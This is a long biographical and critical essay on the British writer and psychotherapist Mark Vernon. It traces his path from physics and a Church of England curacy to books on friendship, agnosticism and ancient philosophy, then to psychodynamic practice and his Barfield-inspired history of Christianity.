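# Mark Vernon: from physics and the priesthood to philosophy and psychotherapy

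## Physics, the Church of England, and the move to philosophy and journalism

Mark Vernon (born 1966) is a British psychotherapist, writer and broadcaster who served as a priest in the Church of England in the 1990s. He writes for general readers about friendship, belief and the inner life. His later books are about the medieval Italian poet Dante, the English poet and engraver William Blake, and Owen Barfield, a twentieth-century philosopher of language who belonged to C. S. Lewis's circle at Oxford. *Mark Vernon*, a short profile from the Temenos Academy, a London teaching charity, lists degrees in theology and physics and a doctorate in ancient Greek philosophy.

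Few people have gone through a physics degree, parish work, a doctorate on the ancient Greeks and clinical training in turn, and then tried to draw on all of them. Parts of this path are more common, as many clergy started out in science and a fair number of priests have retrained as therapists. Vernon has said that he struggled for years to see how the parts of his own path, including physics, fitted together.

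### From Durham to Billingham

Vernon studied physics at Durham University, as a member of St John's College, and took his BSc in 1989. From 1990 to 1993 he trained for ordination at St Stephen's House, an Oxford theological college in the Anglo-Catholic tradition (the wing of the Church of England closest to Roman Catholicism in its worship), and studied for Oxford's Bachelor of Theology degree. In 1993 he became a deacon, the first of the Church's ordained offices, which allowed him to preach, baptise and take funerals. He became a priest in 1994, which also allowed him to preside at communion and pronounce forgiveness of sins.

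Vernon served his curacy, the assistant's post in which a new minister trains, at St Cuthbert's in Billingham, a chemical-industry town on Teesside in the Diocese of Durham. By his own account, he spent two and a half years preaching, baptising, marrying and burying people in a working-class parish. He left about three years after his ordination as deacon, so in or around 1996. The BBC and *Believe it or not*, a 2007 interview in the magazine The Skeptic, both loosely called him an "ex-vicar", but a vicar has charge of a parish and Vernon was a curate.

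Accounts differ on whether Vernon has one theology degree or two. Some mention only the one from Oxford. Goldsmiths' *Science, Religion and the Meaning of Life* (2006), the events page for a talk he gave in London, lists theology degrees from both Oxford and Durham. The Guild of Pastoral Psychology's *Mark Vernon*, a speaker's profile, also lists "two degrees in theology", placed after the physics and before the doctorate. He almost certainly has two. Neither page dates the Durham degree, but since he was in Oxford from 1990 to 1993, he presumably took it either in the year after his physics finals or during his curacy, when he was living in the diocese of Durham.

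The bishop of that diocese when Vernon arrived was David Jenkins, probably the best-known liberal in the Church of England at the time. Jenkins had caused a national row in 1984 by publicly doubting that Christians need to treat the virgin birth as history or think of the resurrection as the revival of a corpse. He retired in 1994, the year Vernon became a priest. The liberal Christianity that Vernon later criticised came in two quite different kinds, and Jenkins, who never doubted that God exists, would have been comfortable with only one of them.

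### What he came to hold against liberal Christianity

Vernon set out the criticism more than twenty years after he left, when he was a practising psychotherapist, and he presented it as his own story. He recalled that when he first became involved in the church as an adult, there was a strong movement towards demythologising, which meant reading the supernatural parts of scripture as symbols whose message people can restate without the supernatural.

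The programme of demythologising goes back to the German New Testament scholar Rudolf Bultmann, who laid it out in a 1941 lecture. The New Testament writers pictured a three-storey universe, with heaven above, hell below, and spirits meddling in the world between. Bultmann thought that modern people could not honestly believe in this picture and did not have to, because it was only a way of conveying a message about human existence: people anxiously try to secure their own lives, fail, and can receive a new life as a gift. Demythologising meant asking what understanding of life a miracle or a descent from heaven expressed, and putting that into words a modern hearer could accept or refuse.

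Vernon says he met a version in which this process turned the symbols into guidance for a moral life. He now objects to that with some passion. He argues that morality works by laws and rules. In his view, it focuses people on what they achieve, when what matters is whether their lives are growing, and it subjects them to judgement without releasing them into anything larger.

A liberal theologian has a good answer to this, at least in theory. Bultmann made nearly the same complaint. He criticised earlier liberal Protestants, especially Adolf von Harnack, for reducing the gospel to timeless religious and moral principles, and as a Lutheran he thought the whole point of the gospel was release from the constant need to achieve. Paul Tillich held that a religious symbol opens up a level of reality that literal speech cannot reach, which makes it much more than a fable with a moral. Vernon's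 objection therefore applies only where demythologising has been reduced to drawing moral lessons. That may well have happened in the English churches he knew around 1990. Sermons often have less depth than the theology behind them, and Vernon's memory is evidence of what those churches preached in a way that Bultmann's intentions are not.

His other target was non-realism about God, the view that religious language and ritual have value though no God exists independently of them. Its leading English advocate was Don Cupitt, a Cambridge theologian and Anglican priest born in Oldham in 1934. Macfarlane (2011), *Don Cupitt*, contains a long filmed interview with him about his life and work. Cupitt's book *Taking Leave of God* (1980) and his BBC television series *The Sea of Faith* (1984) made the position famous. For Cupitt, "God" stood for the highest demands and ideals of the religious life,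 and prayer and worship were practices that shape the people who perform them. He did not see this as debunking religion, and he thought people were more serious about it when they lived religiously for its own sake, with no outside power to reward or threaten them.

There is also a humane case for the position. In Times Higher Education's *A Godless creed*, the Jewish theologian Dan Cohn-Sherbok called it a pity that the Church had marginalised Cupitt, since many Christians who find it hard to believe in God may still want to belong to the tradition. He thought Jews had been much more accepting. The article compares Cupitt to Mordecai Kaplan, the American rabbi who rebuilt Judaism around its civilisation and customs without a supernatural God, and describes a congregation in Detroit that keeps all the festivals but never uses the word "God".

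Vernon agrees with much of this. He says rituals take people out of themselves a little, connect them with a place and its history, and probably do some psychological good. But he objects that if nothing outside believers responds, they have to keep the whole thing going with their own will and energy. He calls this a closed system, and wants one open to the possibility of energy from elsewhere.

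A non-realist can reply that nobody practises religion alone. The liturgy, the music, the buildings and the other people all come from outside the individual believer and help believers keep going, even if none of it comes from outside humanity. The non-realist can add that exhaustion proves nothing about God, since people would long for outside help just as much if there were no God. That second point seems right, so Vernon's objection identifies a difficulty with practising non-realism without showing that non-realism is false. The objection still matters because non-realists recommend religion for what it does for people, and whether people can keep it up is a fair test of that. It does not apply to a liberal like Jenkins, who doubts certain miracles but believes firmly in God.

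Vernon's criticism extends beyond liberals. In a Lent talk on BBC Radio 4, he claimed that Christians either overstress a few narrow beliefs or play them down until they lose their value. The Tablet's reviewer remarked a little drily in *Benefit of the doubt* (2019) that "many an absconding cleric" had diagnosed the same spiritual reductiveness. The standard that Vernon thinks both groups fail to meet became clearer that summer. According to *Back to the faith's mystic roots* in the Church Times (2019), he believes that Christianity has spent the past 500 years losing an ordinary mystical teaching, that each person's life springs from God's life and that each person can discover this. Vernon was in his fifties when he expressed these views, and there is no good reason to suppose that he could have put them that way as a curate in Billingham.

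### Leaving, as he has described it

The same caution applies to what Vernon has said about his state of mind when he left. In a BBC News Magazine essay in December 2006, about ten years after leaving, he wrote that he had "left a confirmed atheist" and had then found unbelief as dissatisfying as full-blown Christianity. Nagy (2006) highlighted the same passage for American readers that week in *Salvation in Uncertainty*. The description of his book *After Atheism* (2007) on his website describes him as leaving "a conviction atheist". He told The Skeptic's interviewer much the same, and she wrote that he was an atheist "with the zeal of the newly-converted" who soon gave it up.

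A later account is somewhat milder. The notes to a podcast interview for the religious think tank Theos, *Elizabeth Oldfield speaks to psychotherapist and writer Mark Vernon* (2020), refer to his time as "nearly an atheist" and to how he returned to experiencing the presence of the divine.

Vernon's "confirmed" and "nearly" describe different degrees of atheism, and he used both words in retrospect, after his position had changed. In 2006 and 2007 he was publicising a book that described his move from priest to atheist to committed agnostic, and a period of firm atheism suits that account. By 2020 he was describing a return, which would make sense even if his belief had only wavered. The safest reading is that for a limited time he stopped believing in God as he had understood him, and that we can no longer tell how far this went.

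Loss of belief was not Vernon's only reason for leaving the Church. He has said that humanist arguments for the death of God swayed him, but he has also cited disillusionment with a church gripped by conflict. He wanted more freedom to ask questions than the institution gave him, a complaint that quite a few clergy share while still believing in God. One of his favourite books was *The Name of the Rose*, Umberto Eco's novel about a murder inquiry in a fourteenth-century monastery. He told The Skeptic that he wondered whether he might have stayed had he lived in those times, when, in his rather generous view, the Church left more room for enquiry.

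### Foucault, the Greeks and Warwick

Around the time he left, Vernon was reading Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian known for his studies of prisons, madness and sexuality. Vernon's *Following Foucault* (1996), an article in the journal *Theology & Sexuality*, shows that he was still writing for theologians. Postmodern theologians, including Cupitt, were using Foucault to support the anti-realism that Vernon would later reject, but Foucault introduced Vernon to the ancient Greeks on friendship, according to Closer to Truth's *Mark Vernon*, an undated profile on the website of an American television series about science and philosophy. The profile adds that Vernon thinks Plato "has it just about right on that one at least".

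Foucault's last books help explain this route. In two volumes published in 1984, he turned from modern institutions to the moral life of Greece and Rome, and asked how people had worked on themselves through what they practised, what they held back from, whom they loved and how they were supposed to treat them. Plato's dialogues on love are central to the first volume, where Foucault was interested in how desire between two people could become lasting friendship and a shared pursuit of truth. Vernon had just left a church that, as he remembered it, offered either moral rules or rituals without a God. Foucault's books would have offered him philosophy as a third kind of discipline, one that aimed to change a person without demanding a creed. This is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because Vernon has since said that work on oneself mattered as much to the ancient philosophers as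 argument did.

He took a doctorate in ancient Greek philosophy at the University of Warwick, probably with a thesis titled "The Philosophy of Friendship". Angela Hobbs (2009), who taught ancient philosophy at Warwick and specialised in Plato, lists a thesis on that subject in her *Curriculum Vitae* among those she had supervised to completion. She does not name the student, but Vernon (2005) published a book with the same title with Palgrave Macmillan, so the student was probably Vernon. He received the degree between about 1996, when he left the ministry, and November 2006, by which time Goldsmiths was advertising him as a PhD. Vernon has said that throughout the doctorate he felt he did not quite understand Plato, although he passed.

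### Loyalty cards and after

Vernon did not go on to a university career. According to his Closer to Truth profile, he went freelance after the *Independent* published his article on supermarket loyalty cards. The cards were topical in the second half of the 1990s, after Tesco launched its Clubcard across Britain in 1995. The profile is undated and puts his start "10 years ago", but it mentions *After Atheism*, a title that dates from 2007, so he cannot have begun much before 1997.

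Although Vernon was a former curate with an interest in Plato, much of his work for some years was about business. Routledge published his first book, *Business: The Key Concepts*, in 2002, three years before his book on friendship. By 2006, according to Goldsmiths, he was writing regularly for the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *New Statesman*, the *Times Literary Supplement* and *The Philosophers' Magazine*, as well as business titles including *Management Today*. He also held an honorary research fellowship at Birkbeck College in London.

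The psychology undergraduate who interviewed Vernon for The Skeptic called him "a jobbing journalist" and meant it kindly. She thought his choice of subjects made him more populist than Alain de Botton, then the best-known popular philosopher in Britain, but that he didn't dumb them down. He told her he wanted to popularise the questions behind his ideas even more than the ideas themselves. His website was getting 1,500 hits a day, and a BBC Online interview about his agnosticism had drawn 250,000 hits on the day it appeared, more than any other item.

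The business journalism seems to have dropped away as his other work grew. He later wrote for the Anglican weekly *Church Times*, the Catholic weekly *The Tablet* and the online magazine *Aeon*, and became a columnist for *The Idler*, a magazine about living well by doing less. He has occasionally returned to physics and cosmology in his articles. The Guild of Pastoral Psychology also lists teaching at The School of Life, talks at festivals from Hay to Edinburgh, and radio work as both presenter and guest. An early radio appearance combined his academic and journalistic work. In February 2006, Melvyn Bragg's *In Our Time*, BBC Radio 4's weekly discussion of the history of ideas, covered friendship, and Hobbs lists the panel as herself, the literary scholar John Mullan and Vernon.

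## Books on friendship, agnosticism and ancient philosophy

Vernon mentioned in a blog post years after his doctorate that his thesis was a reading of the *Lysis*, a short dialogue in which Plato has Socrates ask two boys what a friend is. Each answer they consider fails. A friend can't simply be someone who loves, since people love wine and horses, which don't love them back. Likeness isn't enough either, because bad people would injure each other and good people seem to need nobody. When the boys' minders arrive to take them home, Socrates remarks that he and the boys count themselves as friends but have not discovered what a friend is. The Greek word for running out of answers like this is *aporia*, and much of what Vernon published between 2005 and 2016 starts from it, first about friendship and then about God.

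### Friendship

Palgrave Macmillan lists 8 September 2005 as the publication date of Vernon's *The Philosophy of Friendship*. The revised edition, *The Meaning of Friendship*, followed on 22 April 2010. Vernon dates the revision to 2006 on his own page for the book, but that page also includes a misplaced endorsement of his book on agnosticism, so the publisher's dates are more reliable.

Vernon challenged a general optimism about friends. He saw it in television soaps, where lovers come and go while friends remain, and among sociologists and politicians who hoped that friendship could hold together a society in which families were weaker and people more mobile. He doubted that friendship could do so much, observing that when a lover calls, the lover automatically comes first.

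In *Philosophy and the art of friendship*, an extract from the book's introduction, Vernon concludes that friendship has no unequivocal definition. He begins with Aristotle's minimum, mutual goodwill, which covers a neighbour or a personal trainer as well as someone's oldest friend, but leaves out whatever makes the oldest friend matter. A stricter definition would exclude people whom most of us call friends. Unlike marriage and employment, friendship has no institutional norms or contracts, so friends have to work out for themselves what they owe each other. He thinks the lack of a clear definition is worth knowing about because people are most badly disappointed when they mistake one sort of relationship for another.

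Vernon uses Aristotle's three kinds of friendship to distinguish between friends. Friends of utility get something useful from each other. Friends of pleasure enjoy something together, such as football or gossip. Friends of character love each other for who they are. The first two kinds of friendship tend to fade when the use or enjoyment stops, while friendships of character tend to last. As Trujillo (2023) explains in *Aristotle on Friendship*, Aristotle thought that nobody would choose a life without friends, even if it had every other good.

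Suppose two nurses on the same ward swap shifts, eat lunch together and complain about the same manager. One of them takes a job across town. They meet twice, find they have little to talk about without the ward, and stop meeting. On Aristotle's account, they had a friendship of utility with some pleasure mixed in, and it ended because the reason for it had gone. Both were sincere, and they would have been mistaken only if they had taken it for a friendship of character. Vernon gives the example of a boss and an employee who do make that mistake. After years of late nights and trips abroad, they think they are good friends, until a modest pay rise shows otherwise.

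The classification is not entirely tidy, though. Aristotle also thought that close friends must spend a lot of time together, and Vernon quotes him on how friendships end when friends stop talking. So a friendship of character could also lapse after a change of job, and its ending wouldn't prove that it had only ever been useful. Vernon also treats goodwill as common to all three kinds, but in Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle says that goodwill does not arise from utility or pleasure, and scholars still argue about how to reconcile this with Book VIII. If anything, this helps Vernon's case, since even Aristotle had trouble defining friendship consistently.

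Three early chapters of *The Philosophy of Friendship*, "Friends at Work", "Friends and Lovers" and "Faking It", deal with what strains friendships. Usefulness and power both complicate friendships at work. The Marginalian's *How to Navigate the Complexities and Harness the Rewards of Workplace Friendships* (2014) introduces the chapter on work with the idea that friends must give up power over each other, which a manager can hardly do during an appraisal. Vernon also counts sex among the pleasures that can sustain a friendship, so a friendship between lovers may last only as long as their desire. Pretence is harder to condemn, because most people tell their friends white lies out of kindness.

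In the abstract of his 2005 book on friendship, Vernon argues that Plato and Nietzsche deserve as central a place as Aristotle and Aelred of Rievaulx, because friendship needs their tougher insights if it is to be a full way of life. Aristotle's friends of character are good people who want the best for each other. Aelred, a twelfth-century Yorkshire abbot who reworked Cicero's treatise on friendship for monks, believed that friends could lead each other to God. A reader who knew only these accounts of friendship at its best might become sentimental about it. Friedrich Nietzsche's colder view of pretence helps to explain why Vernon included him. In *Human, All Too Human*, Nietzsche wrote that friendships almost always depend on a few things that the friends never mention, and that they break up once those things come out. He was more generous in the passage on "star friendship" that Philosophy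 Break reprints, where he imagines two estranged friends who keep faith with what they once had, even if they must now be enemies.

Vernon takes from Plato the idea that friendship and philosophy both begin in something people lack. He even says that "doing philosophy and becoming friends are one and the same thing". Mulvey, reviewing *The Meaning of Friendship* in 2010 for the online journal Metapsychology, said this had never occurred to him and found it one of the most interesting claims in the book. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because plenty of people have loyal friends with whom they never examine anything, and philosophers fall out like everyone else. It works better as an account of the friendships Vernon most admires, in which two people can be honest about what they don't understand, including themselves.

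The 2010 revision added material on the internet and a chapter on self-help. Vernon asks whether online life is changing what people mean by a friend. He shares Aristotle's worry about having too many friends, and warns that people easily substitute networking for the friendships it is supposed to produce. In the self-help chapter, he challenges ideas of friendship drawn from evolutionary theory and psychology. His main complaint is that self-help books place the reader at the centre of the universe and turn friends into "service providers". The *Guardian*'s reviewer, however, had approvingly described the first edition as a mix of self-help and technical philosophy.

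The first edition was one of the *Independent*'s books of the year, and Anthony Price, a Birkbeck philosopher who had written on love and friendship in Plato and Aristotle, admired its lucidity and range. Mulvey thought the revised edition intelligent and useful but was exasperated by its misspellings and long, unsourced quotations.

### The agnostic's case

Vernon's book on agnosticism has appeared under three titles. He wanted to call it *Between Beasts and Angels*, according to The Skeptic, but Palgrave published it in 2006 as *Science, Religion and the Meaning of Life*. The November 2007 paperback, which had the same number of pages, was called *After Atheism*. *How to Be an Agnostic*, published in March 2011, is a substantially revised and extended edition named after the original's last chapter. Vernon lists the chapters on how physicists find meaning in their science, on science and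 morality, and on being "spiritual but not religious" as largely or entirely new. The chapters on religious certainty, Christian agnosticism and following Socrates are broadly unchanged, so the central argument dates from 2006.

It begins with Vernon's view that modern people suffer from a "lust for certainty", a phrase he borrowed from John Habgood, a scientist who became Archbishop of York. Among believers he sees it most plainly in fundamentalism, but also in the Church of England's quarrel over homosexuality, where conservative evangelicals had made views on gay relationships a test of whether someone accepted the Bible. He thinks faith used to mean a search for understanding, and that such believers have turned it into a set of statements to accept without question.

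Vernon objects that confident atheists put parts of human experience off limits for fear of sounding religious. He says they also ignore or ridicule questions, such as why there is a universe at all, that he thinks people have to ask even if they never find a conclusive answer. In his BBC essay, Vernon appealed to T. H. Huxley, the Victorian biologist who coined the word "agnostic" as a rebuke to people who presented their opinions about God as facts. Huxley held that nobody had proved or disproved God's existence, and that nobody could.

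Vernon uses Socrates to turn the case for suspending judgement into a way of living. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates hears that the oracle at Delphi has said that no one is wiser than he is. He questions politicians, poets and craftsmen, and finds that they think they know important things which they do not. He decides that he is wiser only in that he doesn't share this illusion. Vernon concludes from the story that wisdom depends on understanding how little one knows, and that people learn this by being questioned, which can be humiliating and can change them. He told The Skeptic that his own turning point was realising that how you live matters more than what you believe.

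Vernon calls agnosticism a practice because his agnostic keeps asking questions, cultivates humility and patience, and treats religious traditions as a store of wisdom even while doubting their doctrines. Someone who is merely undecided can forget about the subject. The ideal is demanding but rather vague. In a *Times Literary Supplement* review that Vernon posted in full on his blog, Timothy McDermott, a translator of Thomas Aquinas, pointed out that *How to Be an Agnostic* is more a plea for certain virtues than a manual. The only techniques he noticed were Socratic questioning and Buddhist mindfulness, both mentioned in passing.

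It is also uncertain whether Socrates was an agnostic in Vernon's sense. According to SSUC Edmonton's *Featured Book*, Vernon describes the key Socratic insight as "that nothing of importance in life can be known with certainty". Yet in the *Apology* Socrates says he knows that it is wrong to do injustice and to disobey a superior, whether god or man. Taggart (2014), in *Socrates contra dogmatism, skepticism, and agnosticism*, argues that Socrates assumed knowledge was possible and lived by whatever views had survived questioning so far, while remaining ready to give them up. That seems closer to Plato's text. It keeps Vernon's emphasis on humility and enquiry, but treats aporia as a stage on the way to better answers, which Socrates would have welcomed.

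### Evasion, atheism or belief?

Many atheists consider agnosticism a way of avoiding the issue. Robin Le Poidevin, writing for Oxford University Press (2010), describes Richard Dawkins's view that agnosticism was perhaps reasonable in Huxley's day, before science could answer some of the believers' awkward questions, but no longer is. Others say that agnostics are atheists who dislike the word. Bertrand Russell lent this view some support in 1953, when he wrote that an agnostic might think God so improbable as to be "not worth considering in practice".

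Vernon answers the charge that he is simply Russell's sort of agnostic in *How to be an agnostic*, an extract from the book in which he sets Russell's replies beside ones he has invented for Socrates. His Socrates also finds much of what people say about the gods unlikely, but thinks it well worth examining because it exposes their assumptions about what human beings are. The two agnostics could therefore agree on how likely God is and still live quite differently. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that only agnostics can do such examining, since some atheists do it too.

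The philosopher Nigel Warburton, an atheist, pressed him harder in a radio debate in July 2009 about whether agnosticism is a cop-out. According to a listener who commented on Law (2009), *Vernon vs. Warburton on agnosticism*, Vernon said that Christianity had grown out of earlier religions such as the Romans'. Warburton pointed out that Vernon was not agnostic about the Roman gods, which raises the question of why he should be agnostic about the Christian one. Another listener recalled that, in reply to the suggestion that this history shows God to be fictitious, Vernon said it is the story of humans grappling to understand the world. As the listener objected, it could be that and still be fiction.

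Vernon's earlier BBC essay contains a better reply, that God "just isn't that kind of concept". On this view, Jupiter is a being within the universe, and people can reasonably conclude that he doesn't exist. God as Aquinas understood him is the reason there is a universe at all, so the lack of evidence for Jupiter has little bearing on him. But anyone who argues this way has already decided which God is worth being agnostic about.

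Julian Baggini, a philosopher who had recommended the first friendship book, attacked the diagnosis itself. In remarks quoted at length in Patheos' *Lusting for Certainty?*, he said he thought many educated liberals lust for uncertainty because they are afraid to judge other people's beliefs. He argued that certainty comes in degrees, and that a mature person lives with only as much uncertainty as there really is. The problem with people who say that the Earth is 6,000 years old, in his view, is that they are wrong, however tentatively they say it. Baggini also gave a talk on the subject in 2011 to the Sea of Faith Network, named after Cupitt's series. Malik, in *The Search for Ethical Concrete*, recalls with pleasure how he challenged the conference's theme.

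Baggini is right about degrees of certainty. People can have good reasons to think something very unlikely without being able to disprove it, so Huxley's point doesn't answer him. Baggini is less fair if he means that Vernon is a relativist. Vernon complained to The Skeptic that "we're obsessed with relativism". He also said that "truth for me is a bad thing", which his interviewer took to mean that he had given up on truth, but he may well have been complaining about people who speak of "truth for me".

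The most telling criticism came from reviewers who thought Vernon was not really undecided. Sally Marlow, who loved *After Atheism* when she reviewed it for The Skeptic, was puzzled that he called himself a "Christian agnostic", since an agnostic presumably doesn't know whether any gods exist. Robinson, a former president of the Rationalist Society of Australia, was blunter in *The Big Questions*, a 2013 review of two later books by Vernon about God. He said that Vernon plainly believed in God and that his agnosticism amounted to saying that God exists but is unknowable. Robinson too found it hard to tell when Vernon was paraphrasing somebody else.

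McDermott, writing from the religious side, saw much the same thing and welcomed it. He wrote that most philosophers know what they mean by God and doubt whether he exists, whereas Aquinas was sure that something we call God exists but didn't know what it was. He expected Vernon's path to "lead onwards", and asked whether not-knowing had limits too. Vernon's books move between these two kinds of ignorance without always distinguishing them. His advertised talk at the Christian festival Greenbelt, *Faith and the Benefit of the Doubt*, leaned towards Aquinas's kind, as it was to look for an "art of doubt" that leads to a deeper connection with the divine. Vernon later returned to a theistic view, so McDermott was right about the direction.

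### Philosophy as a way of life

Vernon did this work with only loose ties to universities. He was billed as a visiting lecturer at Syracuse University and London Metropolitan University for the *In Our Time* discussion, which Braggoscope's *Friendship* (2006) dates to 2 March 2006, and his Birkbeck post was only honorary. He did much of his other teaching at two London ventures that offered philosophy to paying adults, The School of Life and The Idler Academy, an offshoot of the magazine. A *Guardian* column from April 2009, reposted as Subrealism's *the swift collapse of britains major belief system* (2009), presented his School of Life courses as part of a response to religious decline, which had left people needing wisdom about things like failure and death.

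His books on the ancient philosophers suit the same audience. *Plato's Podcasts* (2009) explains their ideas through their life stories. *Happiness and Hemlock* (2016), which began as an Idler guide to ancient philosophy, introduces the Stoics, Epicureans, Platonists and Cynics. In his list of books, Vernon says the ancient sages aimed to change their pupils radically, and contrasts this with philosophy as "a juggling act in your head".

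The French historian Pierre Hadot had made the scholarly case for this view, arguing that ancient philosophers used their doctrines in spiritual exercises, such as daily self-examination or rehearsing one's own death. The American scholar John Cooper objected that this undervalues argument. He thought that for a Stoic, reasoning well was itself the way of life, and that someone who adopted the exercises without the arguments would not be living as a Stoic. Telling philosophy through lives also has a practical drawback, because many of the best stories about the ancient philosophers come from Diogenes Laertius, who wrote centuries after most of them had died and readily included doubtful anecdotes.

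## Psychotherapy, Owen Barfield and Dante

Vernon became a psychotherapist between 2007, when The Skeptic's interviewer called him a jobbing journalist, and November 2015, when the Church Times ran his *The unconscious* (2015) with a byline describing him as a writer and psychotherapist. He says on his website's *Psychotherapy* page that he trained at WPF Therapy in London, but he gives no dates. The initials come from the Westminster Pastoral Foundation, which a Methodist minister set up in 1969, so a former curate would hardly have been unusual there.

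### Training and practice

The public register of the UK Council for Psychotherapy (UKCP) lists Vernon as an accredited psychodynamic psychotherapist. Psychodynamic psychotherapy is a talking therapy descended from psychoanalysis. Its practitioners think that much of what troubles people is unconscious. They pay attention to how people relate to the therapist and to people's defences, the habits that keep painful feelings away. For example, a man who expects every boss to humiliate him may, after a few months, start to hear contempt in his therapist's ordinary questions. The two of them can then look at the expectation while it is happening.

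Vernon has a private practice, which he used to run from consulting rooms in London and now runs online. He sees people on an open-ended basis, usually long-term, and charges £90 a session. He has also worked at the Maudsley, a psychiatric hospital in south London, in a service for people with personality disorders, which are lasting difficulties with emotions and relationships severe enough to disrupt a person's life. Vernon mentions this past work in *About Mark* but doesn't say when he did it.

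He refers prospective clients to a review by the American psychologist Jonathan Shedler, who argued in 2010 that psychodynamic therapy works about as well as better-known treatments and that patients often keep improving after it ends. Critics objected that Shedler had relied on pooled results from trials too different to combine, though later reviews have broadly supported his first claim. Vernon says he also occasionally borrows from "energy psychotherapy", which that evidence doesn't cover. Its practitioners typically have clients tap points on the body to shift blocked energy, but there is little reason to believe this energy exists, even when clients feel better afterwards.

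Vernon has said that he became a therapist rather than an academic philosopher partly because the ancient philosophers expected people to work on themselves. He thought Anglo-American analytic philosophers had no conception of this and suffered from physics envy. The therapy he had during his training had persuaded him that his inner life was worth taking seriously. He also thought therapy resembled Plato's dialogues, because clients too can reach aporia, when they run out of ways to explain themselves. Vernon thinks something can change in both cases if nobody rushes in with another answer.

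This is harsh on analytic philosophers. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared philosophical methods to therapies, and Iris Murdoch based a famous argument on a woman who slowly learns to see her daughter-in-law more justly. Still, a student can get a philosophy degree without attempting this kind of change, whereas trainee psychodynamic therapists must have therapy themselves.

Vernon also believes that therapists have inherited a job the churches used to do. In Theos' *Christianity and Psychotherapy* (2017), he points to Evagrius Ponticus, a fourth-century desert monk who described eight "terrible thoughts" and how to deal with them. Vernon argues that monks and mystics kept up this knowledge until the Reformation, when Luther's wariness of introspection and the closing of the monasteries largely destroyed it. He quotes Carl Jung, who told an audience in 1932 that the clergy were not equipped for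 people's psychic needs. Vernon's history leaves out much Protestant introspection, such as that of the Puritans who filled diaries with self-examination. The closures removed the places where experienced guides taught introspection, a serious loss but a narrower one than Vernon describes.

### Freud, Winnicott and God

Sigmund Freud, a founder of Vernon's profession, thought religion was a symptom and traced belief in God to helplessness. In his account, a small child depends on a father who both protects and frightens it, and an adult who is still helpless before nature and death imagines a greater father. As Vernon sums it up, people project their inner fears onto the sky and try to come to terms with them there.

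Vernon contrasts Freud with Donald Winnicott (1896–1971), an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst. He reports that Winnicott thought everyone would be mad if inner life were only projection. Since most people are sane most of the time, Winnicott reasoned, their fantasies must sometimes connect with reality. His account starts with a hungry baby who imagines being fed. If its mother feeds it at about that moment, the baby has the illusion of having created what it found. Later the child may adopt a blanket and give it a life that cloth doesn't have. Yet the blanket also exists outside the child's imagination, has its own smell and can get lost. Sensible parents don't ask the child whether it found the blanket's importance or made it up. Winnicott thought that art and religion grew out of this same area of experience, between what people imagine and what they find.

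Winnicott gives Vernon a good answer to anyone who dismisses religion merely because fantasy has a part in it. Fantasy also has a part in how people come to love their mothers, and their mothers are real. Freud had already conceded some of this in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), where he defined an illusion as a belief driven by a wish and allowed that it could turn out true. His example was a middle-class girl who believes that a prince will marry her, which has occasionally happened.

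None of this shows that God exists. The mother and the blanket exist whatever the baby imagines, and other people can see them, but believers and atheists disagree about whether the idea of God refers to anything real. Winnicott warned that adults who insist that others accept their private experience as objective fact begin to look mad. The psychoanalyst Ana-María Rizzuto, who used his ideas in 1979 to study how her patients had formed their images of God, deliberately left the question of God's existence to philosophers and theologians.

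In his 2015 essay, Vernon compares Freud's remark that unconscious processes are timeless with the psalm in which a thousand years are like yesterday to God, and concludes that human beings have an eternal dimension. But a childhood hurt that still feels fresh at fifty has lasted only a few decades, which doesn't show that any part of a person is eternal. He is more convincing when he says that God is not the unconscious, and that studying the unconscious can help people imagine the divine.

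### Owen Barfield's fossils

Vernon returned to God mainly through Owen Barfield (1898–1997), who read English at Oxford, worked for much of his life as a London solicitor, and argued for years with his friend C. S. Lewis about whether imagination can give people knowledge. In his early twenties Barfield was badly depressed. Falling in love helped, and so did poetry, because a poem could change how he saw the world if he didn't hurry to decide what it meant. In *The Scandalous Radicality of Owen Barfield's Thought*, Loftin, Leyf and Vernon connect this recovery with his later answer to modern alienation, which didn't require rejecting modernity.

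Barfield looked to the history of words to explain how they could have such power. He treated them as "fossils of the psyche", as the Church Times put it. One example is the Greek *pneuma*, which can mean wind, breath or spirit. In John's Gospel, Jesus tells Nicodemus that the wind blows where it likes and that everyone born of the Spirit is like that. John uses *pneuma* for both wind and Spirit. English translators usually have to use two different words, so the sentence becomes a comparison between two separate things.

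The Victorian scholar Max Müller explained such words as metaphors. He thought people first had a word for moving air and later used it for something invisible inside themselves. Barfield thought Müller was attributing a modern way of thinking to ancient people. To make a metaphor, speakers must already think of wind and spirit as two things, and he saw no evidence that the earliest speakers did. He proposed that the word once had a single, undivided meaning, because people experienced the wind outside them and the life inside them as one. He called this felt connection between a person's inner life and the world "participation". His thesis of the evolution of consciousness holds that the connection itself has changed through history, along with people's ideas about it.

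### *A Secret History of Christianity*

Vernon's *A Secret History of Christianity* (2019) retells the history of the faith on this basis, starting with Barfield's "original participation". Sunley writes in a review of the same title that people in this phase drew no firm line between themselves and the gods, the spirits, the natural world or their dead.

Withdrawal came during the first millennium BCE, when people began to feel that they had inner lives of their own. The Israelites became a people of the book, and their prophets taught them to look for God in the heart more than in sacred places. Socrates did something similar for the Greeks, and Vernon calls him "the Athenian Moses". Vernon even considers a Greek vase painter's discovery of foreshortening momentous, presumably because a foot drawn end-on shows how it looks to one person from one spot.

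Alexander the Great's conquests then brought Jews and Greeks together, and Vernon thinks the two developments met in Jesus, a fully separate individual who was also fully open to God. On Vernon's reading, when Jesus called himself God's son he meant that he and God knew each other intimately, as a son and father do, and that other people could share in this. Saxbee (2019), in *A Secret History of Christianity, by Mark Vernon*, takes Vernon to mean that Jesus doesn't so much save people as enable them to save themselves. Saxbee, a former Bishop of Lincoln, doesn't object to this, but many Christians would, because they believe people can't save themselves. Vernon likes St Paul's language about working out one's own salvation, but Paul's next sentence says that God is at work in the people he is addressing.

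Vernon calls the third phase "reciprocal participation". People keep the separate inner life they have gained but feel that it also reflects the inner life of nature and God. He thinks this phase lasted until the end of the Middle Ages, when the Reformation and the rise of science brought a second withdrawal. Sunley highlights Barfield's observation that words such as "self-confidence" and "self-pity" came into English at this time. Vernon doesn't see the withdrawal as simply a mistake, since it brought science and a stronger sense of the individual. But it left people feeling that the universe was dead, and he thinks they can now recover the connection only through imagination.

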